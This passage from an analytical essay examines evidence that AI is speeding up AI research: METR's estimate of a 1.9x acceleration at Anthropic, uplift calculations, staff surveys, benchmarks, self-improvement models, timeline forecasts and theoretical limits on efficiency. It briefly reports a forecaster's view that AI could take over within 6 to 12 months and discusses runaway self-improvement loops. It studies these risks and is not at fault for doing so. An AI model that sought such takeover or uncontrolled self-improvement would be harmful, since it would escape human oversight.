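METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other factors played a large part in late 2025. If the pace of progress has doubled, that share means AI raised it to about 1.8 times the earlier pace. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest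 cause. For now, AI mostly helps people do research. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though staff described early signs of this.

Anthropic redacted key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Outsiders therefore can't convert the 1.9x into a rate of algorithmic progress, or check why METR attributes most of it to AI. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety.

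Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-driven acceleration at twice the best sustained rate of progress before AI contributed much. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, as Benzinga (2026) reported. Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the report, where its central estimate was just below two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

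### How much faster would researchers have to work?

Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than 2x. Cotra, who wrote Bio Anchors, now works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Her estimate has three steps.

The first step separates algorithms from training compute. AI has not made training compute grow faster, so algorithmic progress has to supply all of the acceleration. If algorithms originally accounted for a share s of the growth in effective compute, measured on a logarithmic scale, and overall progress speeds up by a factor F, algorithmic progress must speed up by

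m = 1 + (F − 1) / s

With F = 2, m is 3 if algorithms supplied half of the growth and 2.5 if they supplied two thirds. Cotra gives a range of 2.5x to 3x, then widens it to 2x to 3x because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain. The range may still be a little low, because if efficiency was growing 3x a year and training compute 5x, algorithms supplied about 41% of the growth (s ≈ 0.41) and m would be 3.5.

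The second step separates labour from experiment compute. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally in a Cobb–Douglas function and that AI does not add experiment compute, so labour must rise by a factor of m², or 4x to 9x. This is equivalent to researchers thinking, reading, writing and doing everything else 4 to 9 times faster, which would achieve more than hiring 4 to 9 times as many people.

The table shows how much labour uplift is needed under other assumptions. The 0.55 weight on labour comes from Ryan Greenblatt, and the one-third weight comes from Ho and Whitfill.

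| Overall speed-up | Algorithms' original share of growth | Speed-up in algorithms | Labour uplift, weight 0.55 | Labour uplift, weight ½ | Labour uplift, weight ⅓ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4x | Two thirds | 1.6x | 2.4x | 2.6x | 4.1x |
| 1.4x | Half | 1.8x | 2.9x | 3.2x | 5.8x |
| 2x | Two thirds | 2.5x | 5.3x | 6.3x | 16x |
| 2x | Half | 3x | 7.4x | 9x | 27x |

All of these figures are based on the assumptions that AI caused the whole speed-up and that extra labour can make up for a shortage of experiment compute. If labour and compute had equal weights and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, extra labour could at most double research input, which would rule out the lower half of the table.

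The third step accounts for research getting harder. Faster progress uses up the easier improvements sooner, and Anthropic's human workforce and compute are growing at roughly their old rates, so AI's contribution has to keep rising to maintain the new pace. Cotra suggests that after several months the necessary uplift might be about 10x, but calls this estimate very uncertain.

In the research equation, the uplift required from AI depends heavily on how long AI has been driving the faster pace. Suppose algorithmic progress was originally 3x a year and has sped up by 2.5x. With equal weights, the initial uplift is 6.3x. If the return to research r is 2, the uplift needed to sustain that pace is about 9x after three months and 32x after a year. If r is 1, it is 14x after three months and about 170x after a year. An uplift of 10x is therefore plausible only if AI has been driving the faster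 pace for just a few months. This is consistent with METR's view that other factors mattered more in late 2025.

Cotra points out that Anthropic's staff report an uplift of about 12x from internal models, close to her 10x. But the 12x is an average from informal Slack polls answered with emoji reactions, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. Her calculation is also sensitive to the acceleration it starts from. If the true acceleration is 1.4x, the figure METR got when it included all developers, equal weights imply an initial uplift of only about 3x.

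### What more code says about research

Anthropic publishes much more about its code than about its algorithms. Its *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few percent before early 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, engineers merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since it is based on lines of code, regardless of quality.

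Kwa estimates what the 8x implies for research. He assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI doesn't help with the other half. Under a Cobb–Douglas function, the uplift is 8^0.5, or about 2.8x.

The estimated uplift barely changes if code is a better or worse substitute for other work. If it is a poor substitute (an elasticity of 0.5), researchers would have moved time away from coding, so to produce 8 times as much code they would have needed AI to make them 23 times faster at it. The uplift is then 2.75x. If code is a very good substitute (an elasticity of 3), researchers would spend nearly all their time coding, AI would have made them only 4.2 times faster at it, and the uplift is 3.1x.

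The quality of the code matters more. AI may speed up unimportant code much more than important code, which lowers the estimate to between 2.3x and 2.7x. It may also write more lines for the same task. In an earlier METR trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Correcting for a middle value of 1.8x lowers the uplift to about 2x. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5x. His colleague Nate Rush objected that AI code might be 1.5 times as wordy and half of it nearly worthless, which would leave less than a threefold increase in useful code and, by Kwa's formula, an uplift of 1.6x.

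In an October 2026 securities filing reported by Infobae, Anthropic said daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level, up from the earlier 8x. Kwa's basic formula would give an uplift of 6.7x, within Cotra's initial range of 4x to 9x. However, his result is insensitive to the elasticity only when code output has risen about 7-fold. At 45x, the same model gives 3.7x with an elasticity of 0.5 and 12x with an elasticity of 2. Code output also rose more than fivefold from one quarter to the next, which makes it more likely that much of the new code adds little to research.

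More direct evidence comes from Anthropic, which estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. If Claude did that 26% alone and gave no help with the rest, research would be 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast. The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, because people still supervise the work it leads. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind the 26%, so the estimate is better evidence of a rapid increase than of the exact share.

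### How reliable are self-reports?

Self-reported estimates of productivity have been wrong before, even about whether AI sped people up or slowed them down. In a METR trial in early 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on tasks that METR randomly assigned to be done with or without AI. They thought AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had made them about 20% slower. Tools have improved so much since then that the slowdown no longer applies, and by 2026 so many developers were unwilling to work without AI that METR could not repeat the experiment in the same way. But the trial is still the clearest evidence that people can badly misjudge their own speed.

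Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers and 71 researchers. The median respondent reported working 3 times faster with AI but producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how the question was worded. METR had expected a gap like this, because people use AI for jobs they wouldn't otherwise have thought worth doing, such as building an interactive display of their data. On one of the value questions, the median was 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, with a forecast of 2.5x for March 2027.

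The value estimates are the better guide to research progress, but even they may be too high. Seven respondents gave at least two value estimates of 10x or more. METR could examine public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own employees, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiastic users may have been more likely to take part.

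Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026, and the median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce about 4 times as much as they could with no AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research considered it very unlikely that the model was as useful as having everyone work 4 times faster at everything. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

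The rise from 4x in March to 12x in October probably reflects a real improvement in the models. But the two polls covered different groups and used different methods, so they don't establish that the speedup tripled in seven months. Respondents in October also estimated how much faster they did their own work, and research as a whole may speed up less than that, because a researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour may still wait days for the result.

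### Tests on training code and research judgement

Benchmarks avoid the problem of self-reporting, but their results depend heavily on how much people have already improved the code. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster, so the starting code leaves plenty of room for improvement.

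METR (2026) used a much harder starting point, the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model quickly, which Gundlach also studied. By March 2026, contestants had reduced the training time to 85.56 seconds. METR had AI agents start from this record and measured their "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person would achieve as much as the AI for the same money. AI is the cheaper choice only below that budget.

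METR estimated from interviews with two leading contestants that each further 1% improvement cost about $2,500 in human labour. It then spent more than $10,000 on AI runs. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had been only random variation in running times, and their final programs were no faster when METR retested them. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, but the longest expenditure horizon was about $3,000, which corresponds to a gain of just over 1%.

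Agents working alone therefore added little to code that experts had already optimised. The study doesn't test the more common arrangement, in which people work with AI to find improvements. It also predates several stronger models. The Decoder noted that it didn't include Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models. In November 2026 tests by Kinniment and colleagues, public models usually matched or beat the skilled human participants on coding and optimisation tasks.

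There is less evidence on research judgement. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had followed an unhelpful direction, and asked Claude models what they would have done next. A separate Claude model, which could see how each session ended, judged the answers. Opus 4.5 beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. Because Anthropic chose moments when people had gone wrong, the scores show that the models improved, but not that Claude has better judgement than its users.

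In another experiment, Claude agents studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the performance gap between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct answers, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000 of compute. Two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and the scoring method. The result also did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

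Most of this evidence, including AECI, concerns tasks with clear goals and checkable answers. Naam's September 2026 figures imply 80% time horizons of only about 12 minutes on OpenAI's internal work and 9 minutes on Google's. A model may therefore greatly speed up well-defined experiments while people still have to guide much of the surrounding work.

### Other causes of the late-2025 rise

Anthropic's faster progress may have begun for reasons unrelated to AI assistance. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a pseudonymous AI commentator's running page of notes, compares Anthropic with OpenAI in an entry written after METR's assessment. The slope of OpenAI's scores on the public ECI roughly doubled in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's didn't double until late 2025. Few people credited coding agents with OpenAI's rise, because the agents of 2024 were too weak.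 Anthropic may have scaled up reinforcement learning for reasoning a year later than OpenAI did.

Epoch AI provides some support for this. It found acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability. Two separate trends describe this acceleration best, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as other models. The explanation also fits the 1.4x figure for all developers better than a general effect of coding agents, since researchers at other companies use such agents too.

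A second possibility is that the jump at Mythos Preview, which is probably an unusually large model, distorted the trend. Progress might then slow again, as Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests. METR's later data are evidence against a jump alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7x to 1.9x, when a return to the old pace should have lowered it. But a jump could still explain part of the rise. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fits the data well.

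METR's 80% figure is compatible with much of this, because it describes what was causing the faster pace in October 2026, not what started it. The public data can't show whether or when AI became the main cause. If AI assistance is now that powerful, OpenAI should be seeing a second acceleration on top of the one in 2024. METR's time horizons for public models show no clear sign of one, since their doubling time has barely changed since 2025. Unreleased models could be progressing faster, but only Anthropic has let METR make this kind of measurement.

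## Could AI-driven acceleration sustain itself?

AI can make algorithmic progress faster without making it accelerate indefinitely. If AI systems triple a laboratory's research input and then stop getting better at research, progress speeds up, then slows again as improvements get harder to find. In a self-sustaining acceleration, better algorithms produce AI that is better at research, and that AI finds the next improvements sooner. The pace then keeps rising even if the number of people and chips stays the same.

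The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues argue that even full automation may not be enough, because each improvement could raise the difficulty of finding the next one more than it helps the search.

### Forethought's loop

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson ask what happens once AI can do all AI research. A laboratory could run far more automated researchers than there are leading human ones, so progress would speed up at once. More efficient algorithms would then let the same chips run more automated researchers, so AI labour would grow in proportion to efficiency A. Putting A in place of research input in the research equation gives

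g_A ∝ A^λ · A^(−β) = A^(λ−β)

The growth rate rises with efficiency if λ is greater than β, meaning r is greater than 1, which Eth and Davidson think is probably the case. They estimate that efficiency doubles about every six months, a compromise between eight months for training and about four for running models. The four-month figure also includes the effects of cheaper hardware and lower profit margins.

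They see the fixed supply of compute for experiments and the months needed for training runs as the main obstacles. They respond that better algorithms also let experiments and training runs need less compute and finish faster.

Davidson and Houlden turned the argument into a simulation for Forethought, with compute held constant. It has three main parameters.

| Parameter | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
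| Initial speed-up in algorithmic progress from full automation | 2x to 32x, median 8x | Small surveys and rough calculations |
| Return to research, adjusted for limited compute | 0.4 to 3.6, median 1.2 | Past data and judgement |
| Efficiency gains left before a limit | 6 to 16 orders of magnitude | Largely guesswork |

To estimate the initial speed-up, they imagined replacing each researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems working 30 times as fast. Five researchers in one survey thought this would speed up overall AI progress by 2x to 20x. Their average was 5x, or about 10x for algorithms alone. But if labour and experiment compute had equal weights and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, this 900-fold increase in labour would not quite double research input without more compute.

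Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before, where p reflects the diminishing returns to adding more researchers. With r at its median of 1.2 and p at, say, 0.3, each doubling takes about 3% less time than the last. That acceleration is self-sustaining, but so gradual that efficiency would have to rise a million-fold before the pace doubled.

The simulation gives about a 60% chance that AI makes at least three years of progress, at recent rates, within one year, and about a 20% chance of at least ten years. Feedback adds little to these probabilities. Algorithms supplied half of recent progress in the model, so if algorithmic progress sped up once, by the initial amount, and then held that pace for a year, three years of progress would take a 6x speed-up and ten years would take 20x. With speed-ups spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 2x to 32x, the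 chances are 60% and 17%, almost the same as in the full simulation, so its results are mainly a forecast of a large one-time speed-up.

Davidson and Houlden say they don't put much faith in the simulation's specific numbers. Thorstad (2024) objects more broadly in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the case for rapid self-improvement rests on growth assumptions with too little support. The simulation's assumptions are at least explicit, but there is still little evidence for them.

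Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) identifies another problem with such equations. They treat improvement as continuous, although designing, training and testing a new system takes time. If one generation took eight months and each later one took half as long as the one before, infinitely many would fit into 16 months, and the equations would give infinite capability. If every generation took at least a month, at most 12 would fit into a year. Even with such a minimum, growth could be faster than exponential, and the paper considers this the default.

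### The condition for a self-sustaining loop

Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition that also applies while people still do much of the research. The growth rate of efficiency is g_A = R^λ · A^(−β), where R is research input. Suppose A rises by 1%. AI capability then rises by k%, and if each 1% of capability adds u% to research input, R rises by u · k%. The term R^λ rises by λ · u · k%, while A^(−β) falls by β%. Growth therefore speeds up only if λ · u · k is greater than β. Dividing by β gives

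r · u · k > 1

They use their estimate of 1 for r. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), treating one point as one unit on a logarithmic scale. From the relationship between compute and ECI scores, they get a k of about 6.5, so a tenfold increase in efficiency adds about 15 points. The condition is then 1 × u × 6.5 > 1, or u > 0.15, which means each additional ECI point has to raise research input by more than about 15%.

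Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. Cunningham and colleagues assume that AI gave no clear uplift at that time, and take the later uplift, 4x, from Anthropic's staff survey. Uplift therefore grew by ln 4 / 16, or about 9%, per point. The product r · u · k is 0.56, so the loop is a little over half as strong as it must be to sustain itself. To reach that threshold, research input would have had to rise about 12-fold over those 16 points.

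Even 9% is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the 4x figure is very likely an overestimate, and it measures labour, which is only one part of research input. If labour and experiment compute had equal weights in a Cobb–Douglas function, 4x the labour would double research input, an increase of about 4% a point.

The value of r matters just as much. If efficiency grows 10x a year instead of 3x, r is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, which the 9% estimate would exceed. But higher estimates of efficiency growth often come from finding that extra compute adds less capability, which means a smaller k and raises the threshold again.

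A loop below the threshold can still speed up progress a great deal. If outside inputs grow at a rate g₀, research input grows at g₀ + u · k · g_A, and in steady growth

g_A = r · g₀ / (1 − r · u · k)

With a product of 0.56, progress is eventually 2.3 times as fast as outside inputs alone would make it, but it would slow if the numbers of people and chips stopped growing. A doubling of the pace, such as METR found at Anthropic, is therefore not enough to show that the acceleration can sustain itself.

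### What METR's findings change

Cunningham and colleagues published their estimate in September 2026, two months before METR's report. If AI has since made algorithmic progress 2.5x as fast, which fits METR's central estimate, research input must have risen at least 2.5-fold. Spread over 16 ECI points, a 2.5-fold increase is only about 6% a point. It would reach 15% a point only if the whole increase happened within about six points. METR thinks AI became the main cause only recently, which makes a short period more plausible, but the public evidence isn't enough to date the change precisely.

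Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of about 12x in October. Over the same 16 points, that would be 15.5% a point, almost exactly at the threshold. But the 12x came from informal polls about models probably stronger than Opus 4.8, so the gain should be spread over more points, which lowers the rate per point. This later evidence makes it more likely that the loop is close to sustaining itself, but doesn't show that it already does.

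Cotra notes that if the acceleration keeps compounding, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz adds that METR found no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. That is weak evidence for the extrapolation, because a shortage of experiment compute or human judgement might not matter until AI does much more of the work.

The AI Futures Project changed its forecast sharply. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They had begun to extrapolate the speed-up AI gives to programmers, because nobody knew what time horizon an AI would need to automate coding, or whether any finite one would be enough. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR's findings imply AI has made overall progress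 1.7 times as fast. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given a speed-up that large less than a 4% chance of happening by then.

All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless people deliberately slow development. They define this as AI good enough that a company would rather use it alone than employ a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI that can automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

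| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in research taste | July or September 2027 | Nobody has measured research taste directly |
| Extend staff reports of labour uplift | Mid-2028 | People often misjudge their own speed |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on automated tasks | Late 2027 | Anthropic rated its own work |
| Extend the growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 | Depends on how much AI helped a year earlier |
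| Davidson's simplified model | Sometime in 2027 | Assumes a self-sustaining loop |
| Keep only AI Futures Model runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 | Discards nearly all of the model's runs |

The close agreement between these dates is only limited evidence that they are right, because most of the methods use METR's estimate or Anthropic's own reports. The simple extrapolations of research taste, uplift and automated tasks could also give dates that are too late, because they leave out any further speed-up from automation.

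Filtering the model's runs to keep those that fit the measurement is especially risky. When a model assigns a probability under 4% to something that then happens, its structure may be wrong, and the few runs that fit may do so for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the mismatch and reached no firm conclusion. One possible cause is the AI Futures Project's December 2025 decision to assume less help from AI before full automation. The measured speed-up of 1.7x may also be too high. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up of only 1.3x, so a forecaster who previously thought 1.7x very unlikely should not treat it as established.

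Outsiders can't settle this question without the evidence Anthropic redacted. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) notes that the company was then preparing to sell shares and hoped for a valuation of $1.4 trillion. Some prominent forecasters have nonetheless become more worried. *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who argued for continuous progress in 2018, now thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months.

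### The case that the gains run out

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, argues that the loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, which would put r · u · k in the condition above at 0.1 to 0.2. If r is 1 and k is 6.5, AI would have raised research input by only 1.3x to 1.6x over the 16 points. That now looks low for Anthropic, but it would be closer to the truth if the real acceleration is at the bottom of METR's range.

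Naam also argued in September that there was no sign of acceleration. METR's later report directly answers that claim, at least for one company and for well-specified tasks. He is right that research gets harder, but r already accounts for this, so it isn't an additional reason to expect the loop to fail. His objection that real research is harder than benchmarks is still strong, because METR's main measurement comes from benchmarks.

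In a sequel, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) doubts that large numbers of agents working in parallel would bring dramatic gains. Lambert (2026) takes a similar middle position in *Lossy self-improvement*, expecting AI tools to bring a year or more of rapid progress but not a fast takeoff.

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, explain how AI could speed up research repeatedly without starting a runaway loop. They compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. People can reach all of them, while AI agents can reach only the low ones, though they pick those more cheaply. If h is the share within the agents' reach, the share left unpicked is

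h · e^(−aX − bY) + (1 − h) · e^(−aX)

Here X is spending on people, Y is spending on agents, and a and b are the rates at which each finds apples. If h is one half, even unlimited spending on agents leaves half of the apples on the tree. People then have to keep finding apples at their old rate until a better model can reach higher. A second agent doesn't help much, because it finds the same apples as the first.

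The evidence in early 2026 fitted this picture. In two days, an agent run by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried about 700 changes to a small training program and found about 20 that helped, cutting training time by 11%. The changes were mostly adjustments to settings. In the NanoGPT speedrun, two improvements from AI systems saved about 1% each, whereas Muon, an optimiser invented by people, had saved 21%. Cunningham and Shetty estimated that agents could improve a well-optimised program by as much as a professional would in a week to a month before getting stuck. Those results are now out of date, since newer models usually match or beat the skilled people they are compared with on optimisation tasks.

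The model allows for self-sustaining acceleration if doubling the agents' time horizon lets them improve the next generation by more than another doubling. That requires enough undiscovered improvements just beyond the agents' current abilities. Frequent releases could make a series of one-time gains look like steady acceleration. The model leaves out the help AI gives to human researchers, which METR thinks is still the main way AI contributes.

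### Acceleration on easily checked tasks

Progress in algorithm design could accelerate while barely affecting other work. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the wider economy. The loop requires only the narrow ones. AI might improve rapidly at coding, mathematics and training efficiency while improving slowly at jobs with no clear test of success. METR's finding fits this possibility because it concerns well-specified tasks.

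A narrow acceleration may also stall. Suppose training involves two processes that each use half of the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI eliminates the compute needed for that process, total efficiency only doubles. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, and expect the largest gains where ideas are easy to test, such as making models cheaper to run. New model designs are harder to test and could limit overall progress.

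However, progress on easily checked tasks could lead to progress on other tasks. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an AI trying to raise benchmark scores might discover a way of learning from far fewer examples, which would help with almost everything. Lower running costs would also let a laboratory run more AI researchers, adding a second feedback loop. Cunningham and colleagues consider this loop weak at present, because METR's agents gained little from extra spending on the NanoGPT speedrun.

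### More AI researchers, or more capable ones?

Forethought's model treats many weak researchers as equivalent to one strong researcher. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* objects that no number of first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. It therefore argues that acceleration can sustain itself only if the range of research tasks AI can do grows quickly enough and the compute needed to run AI keeps falling, so that a fixed number of chips supplies ever more labour.

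Automating more research tasks and making AI labour more efficient cannot replace each other. In the paper's baseline, unlimited AI labour would raise research output about sixfold if AI could do half of all research tasks, and about 370-fold if it could do 90%. But reaching those maximums requires ever more AI labour, and without efficiency gains a laboratory would only be spreading the same labour over more tasks.

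The paper calculates a return for each of the two conditions, and a condition holds only if its return exceeds 1. Running efficiency grows about 2.5x a year and research staff about 2.4x, so the efficiency return is 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. The capability return is 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22. Both conditions hold in 49% of simulations. The paper warns that this figure is not the probability of a software-driven explosion, and its model leaves out shortages of compute for experiments and training.

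The capability return depends on an indirect measure that combines METR's time horizons with the lengths of METR's test tasks. This measure implies that the share of research only people can do shrinks by about 92% a year. Anthropic's estimate of how much of its research Claude led between February and August 2026 suggests that the share led by people was shrinking by about 44% a year. Using that slower rate would lower the capability return to about 0.8, below the threshold. The comparison is rough, because AI may be able to do work that it doesn't yet lead, and adoption was speeding up during those months. Still, it makes the paper's conclusion that efficiency is the likelier bottleneck less secure.

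The rate of efficiency progress affects the result most. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest progress, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Knowing the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together.

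## Is there a ceiling on efficiency?

Both a self-sustaining acceleration and a steady trend of 3x a year would have to stop once efficiency reached its limit. Some limit must exist, since no model can learn from trillions of words without doing any arithmetic. Mathematicians have proved several limits on learning and on computation, but none yet gives the minimum compute needed for a given capability. Forecasters therefore have to guess, and their central estimates range from 10,000 to a trillion times today's efficiency.

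### What learning theory proves

The scaling laws for language models include an error that no model can remove. After the words "the coin came up", for example, even a perfect model has an average error of one bit on the next word. The general form of this minimum is the conditional entropy:

H(Y|X) = −Σ p(x, y) · log₂ p(y|x)

X is the model's input, Y is what it has to predict, and the sum runs over every possible pair. Qi (2026), in *Conjugate Learning Theory*, proves that a model's error on its training data has a similar minimum, whatever the model's design. Suppose the same input appears ten times, seven with one label and three with another. Any model does best by predicting 70% and 30%, which still leaves an average error of 0.88 bits.

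The minimum certainly exists, but nobody knows how large it is for real text. The value of 1.9 that Gundlach and colleagues used came from fitting a curve. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) builds the minimum into its measure of AI capability, and allows a conservative reference value where theory doesn't supply one. The minimum also depends on how much text the model is given, because some words that are unpredictable from one page are easy to predict from the whole book.

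This is a ceiling on performance rather than on efficiency, since developers could keep finding ways to reach it with less compute. Cunningham and colleagues note that efficiency gains could even accelerate while capability levelled off.

Learning theory also gives a minimum error for a given number of examples. If a table holds 1,000 yes-or-no facts with no pattern connecting them, a learner that has seen 600 can only guess the other 400, so on average it gets at least 20% of the table wrong. Noise in the examples sets a similar limit. Even the best statistical method needs about 27,000 tosses to distinguish, with 95% reliability, a fair coin from one that lands heads 51% of the time.

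These results concern the number of examples, and the amount of arithmetic a learner does on each one can vary widely. By themselves, they imply a minimum amount of compute only because the learner has to read the examples. DeepSeek trained V4 Pro on 33 trillion tokens with 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Even if somebody proved that an equally good model must read all 33 trillion, this would imply a minimum of only one operation per token, about 300 billion times less compute than DeepSeek used.

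Nobody can prove that such a model needs that many tokens, either. If the 1,000 facts followed a simple rule, a few examples might be enough for a learner that already favoured simple rules. Language is full of patterns, and no one has described them completely enough to calculate how many examples a model needs to reach a given exam score.

### Matrix multiplication

*GATE* notes that many standard algorithms already match a proven minimum amount of computation, and infers that the efficiency of AI software very likely has an upper limit too. OpenAI's AI systems have now found such a minimum for matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the arithmetic in training.

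Multiplying two n × n matrices by the schoolbook method takes n³ multiplications, because the result has n² entries and each is a sum of n products. In 1969, Volker Strassen divided each matrix into four blocks and found a way to multiply them using seven block multiplications instead of eight. Using the same method for each block multiplication reduces the total to about n^2.81. The exponent of matrix multiplication is the lowest power of n that any method can approach. It can't be below 2, because the result has n² entries, and many researchers expected it to be exactly 2.

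In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that an exponent of 9/4 is achievable for matrix multiplication, and outside mathematicians have since proved this in other ways. In November it released a proof that no lower exponent is achievable, with the exponent formalised in Lean, a program that checks proofs. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) outlines the November proof, which is by contradiction. A method that beat 9/4 could be used to repeatedly compress certain networks that check whether all the words in a list are different. A separate theorem limits how far those networks can be compressed, and enough rounds would exceed that limit.

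| Method | Exponent | Multiplications at n = 10,000, without constants |
|---|---|---|
| Schoolbook | 3 | 10¹² |
| Strassen (1969) | 2.81 | 1.7 × 10¹¹ |
| Best before OpenAI's results | 2.371 | 3 × 10⁹ |
| Proved optimum | 2.25 | 10⁹ |

At this size, the schoolbook method and the optimum differ by a factor of 1,000. OpenAI's November paper also gives a minimum for each size of n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, which is 500 million here. The Lean proof doesn't cover this exact figure, but if the figure is correct, multiplying such matrices exactly will always take at least 1/2,000 of the schoolbook number.

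Constant factors may cancel the whole gain in practice. Alman and Yu (2024), in *Improving the Leading Constant of Matrix Multiplication*, warn that recursive designs quickly lead to large ones. Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, gives an explicit method for reaching 9/4 and calls it "galactic" because its constants are enormous. The method gets c + 2 products of polynomials from only c multiplications, at the cost of making the polynomials slightly longer. For a given c, it can get as close as one likes to the exponent

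(3/2) · ln(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / ln(1 + 2/c)

With c = 10 this is 2.37, about the same as the old record, and with c = 100 it is 2.26. But at c = 100 each step yields only 2% more products, so the method has to combine many steps to save anything. If the constant factor were 1,000, the method would be faster than the schoolbook one only above n = 10,000. If it were a million, n would have to exceed 100 million, where a single matrix has 10¹⁶ entries. Maier expects no change to practical computing.

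The theorem also does not set a minimum for training, because it covers exact products of arbitrary matrices, and a training method may not need them. DeepSeek-V3 uses only a minority of its parameters for each token and does most of its multiplications with rounded 8-bit numbers. The limit would not apply to a learning algorithm that avoided large matrices.

Physics also limits the energy efficiency of chips. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) uses Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, to calculate that ordinary computing can't exceed about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule, compared with 10¹³ today. This restricts how much arithmetic the world can do with a given amount of energy, but not how much capability a developer can get from each operation.

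### Where *GATE*'s cap comes from

Epoch AI calls the cap in *GATE* "highly speculative" and gives three rough arguments for it. One starts from a theorem that a model needs at least n × d parameters to fit n examples smoothly, where d is the number of dimensions in which the examples really vary. For ImageNet, Epoch AI uses an n of 1,000 and a d of 40, which gives 40,000 parameters. It then assumes 400 tokens per image and applies the usual formula for training compute:

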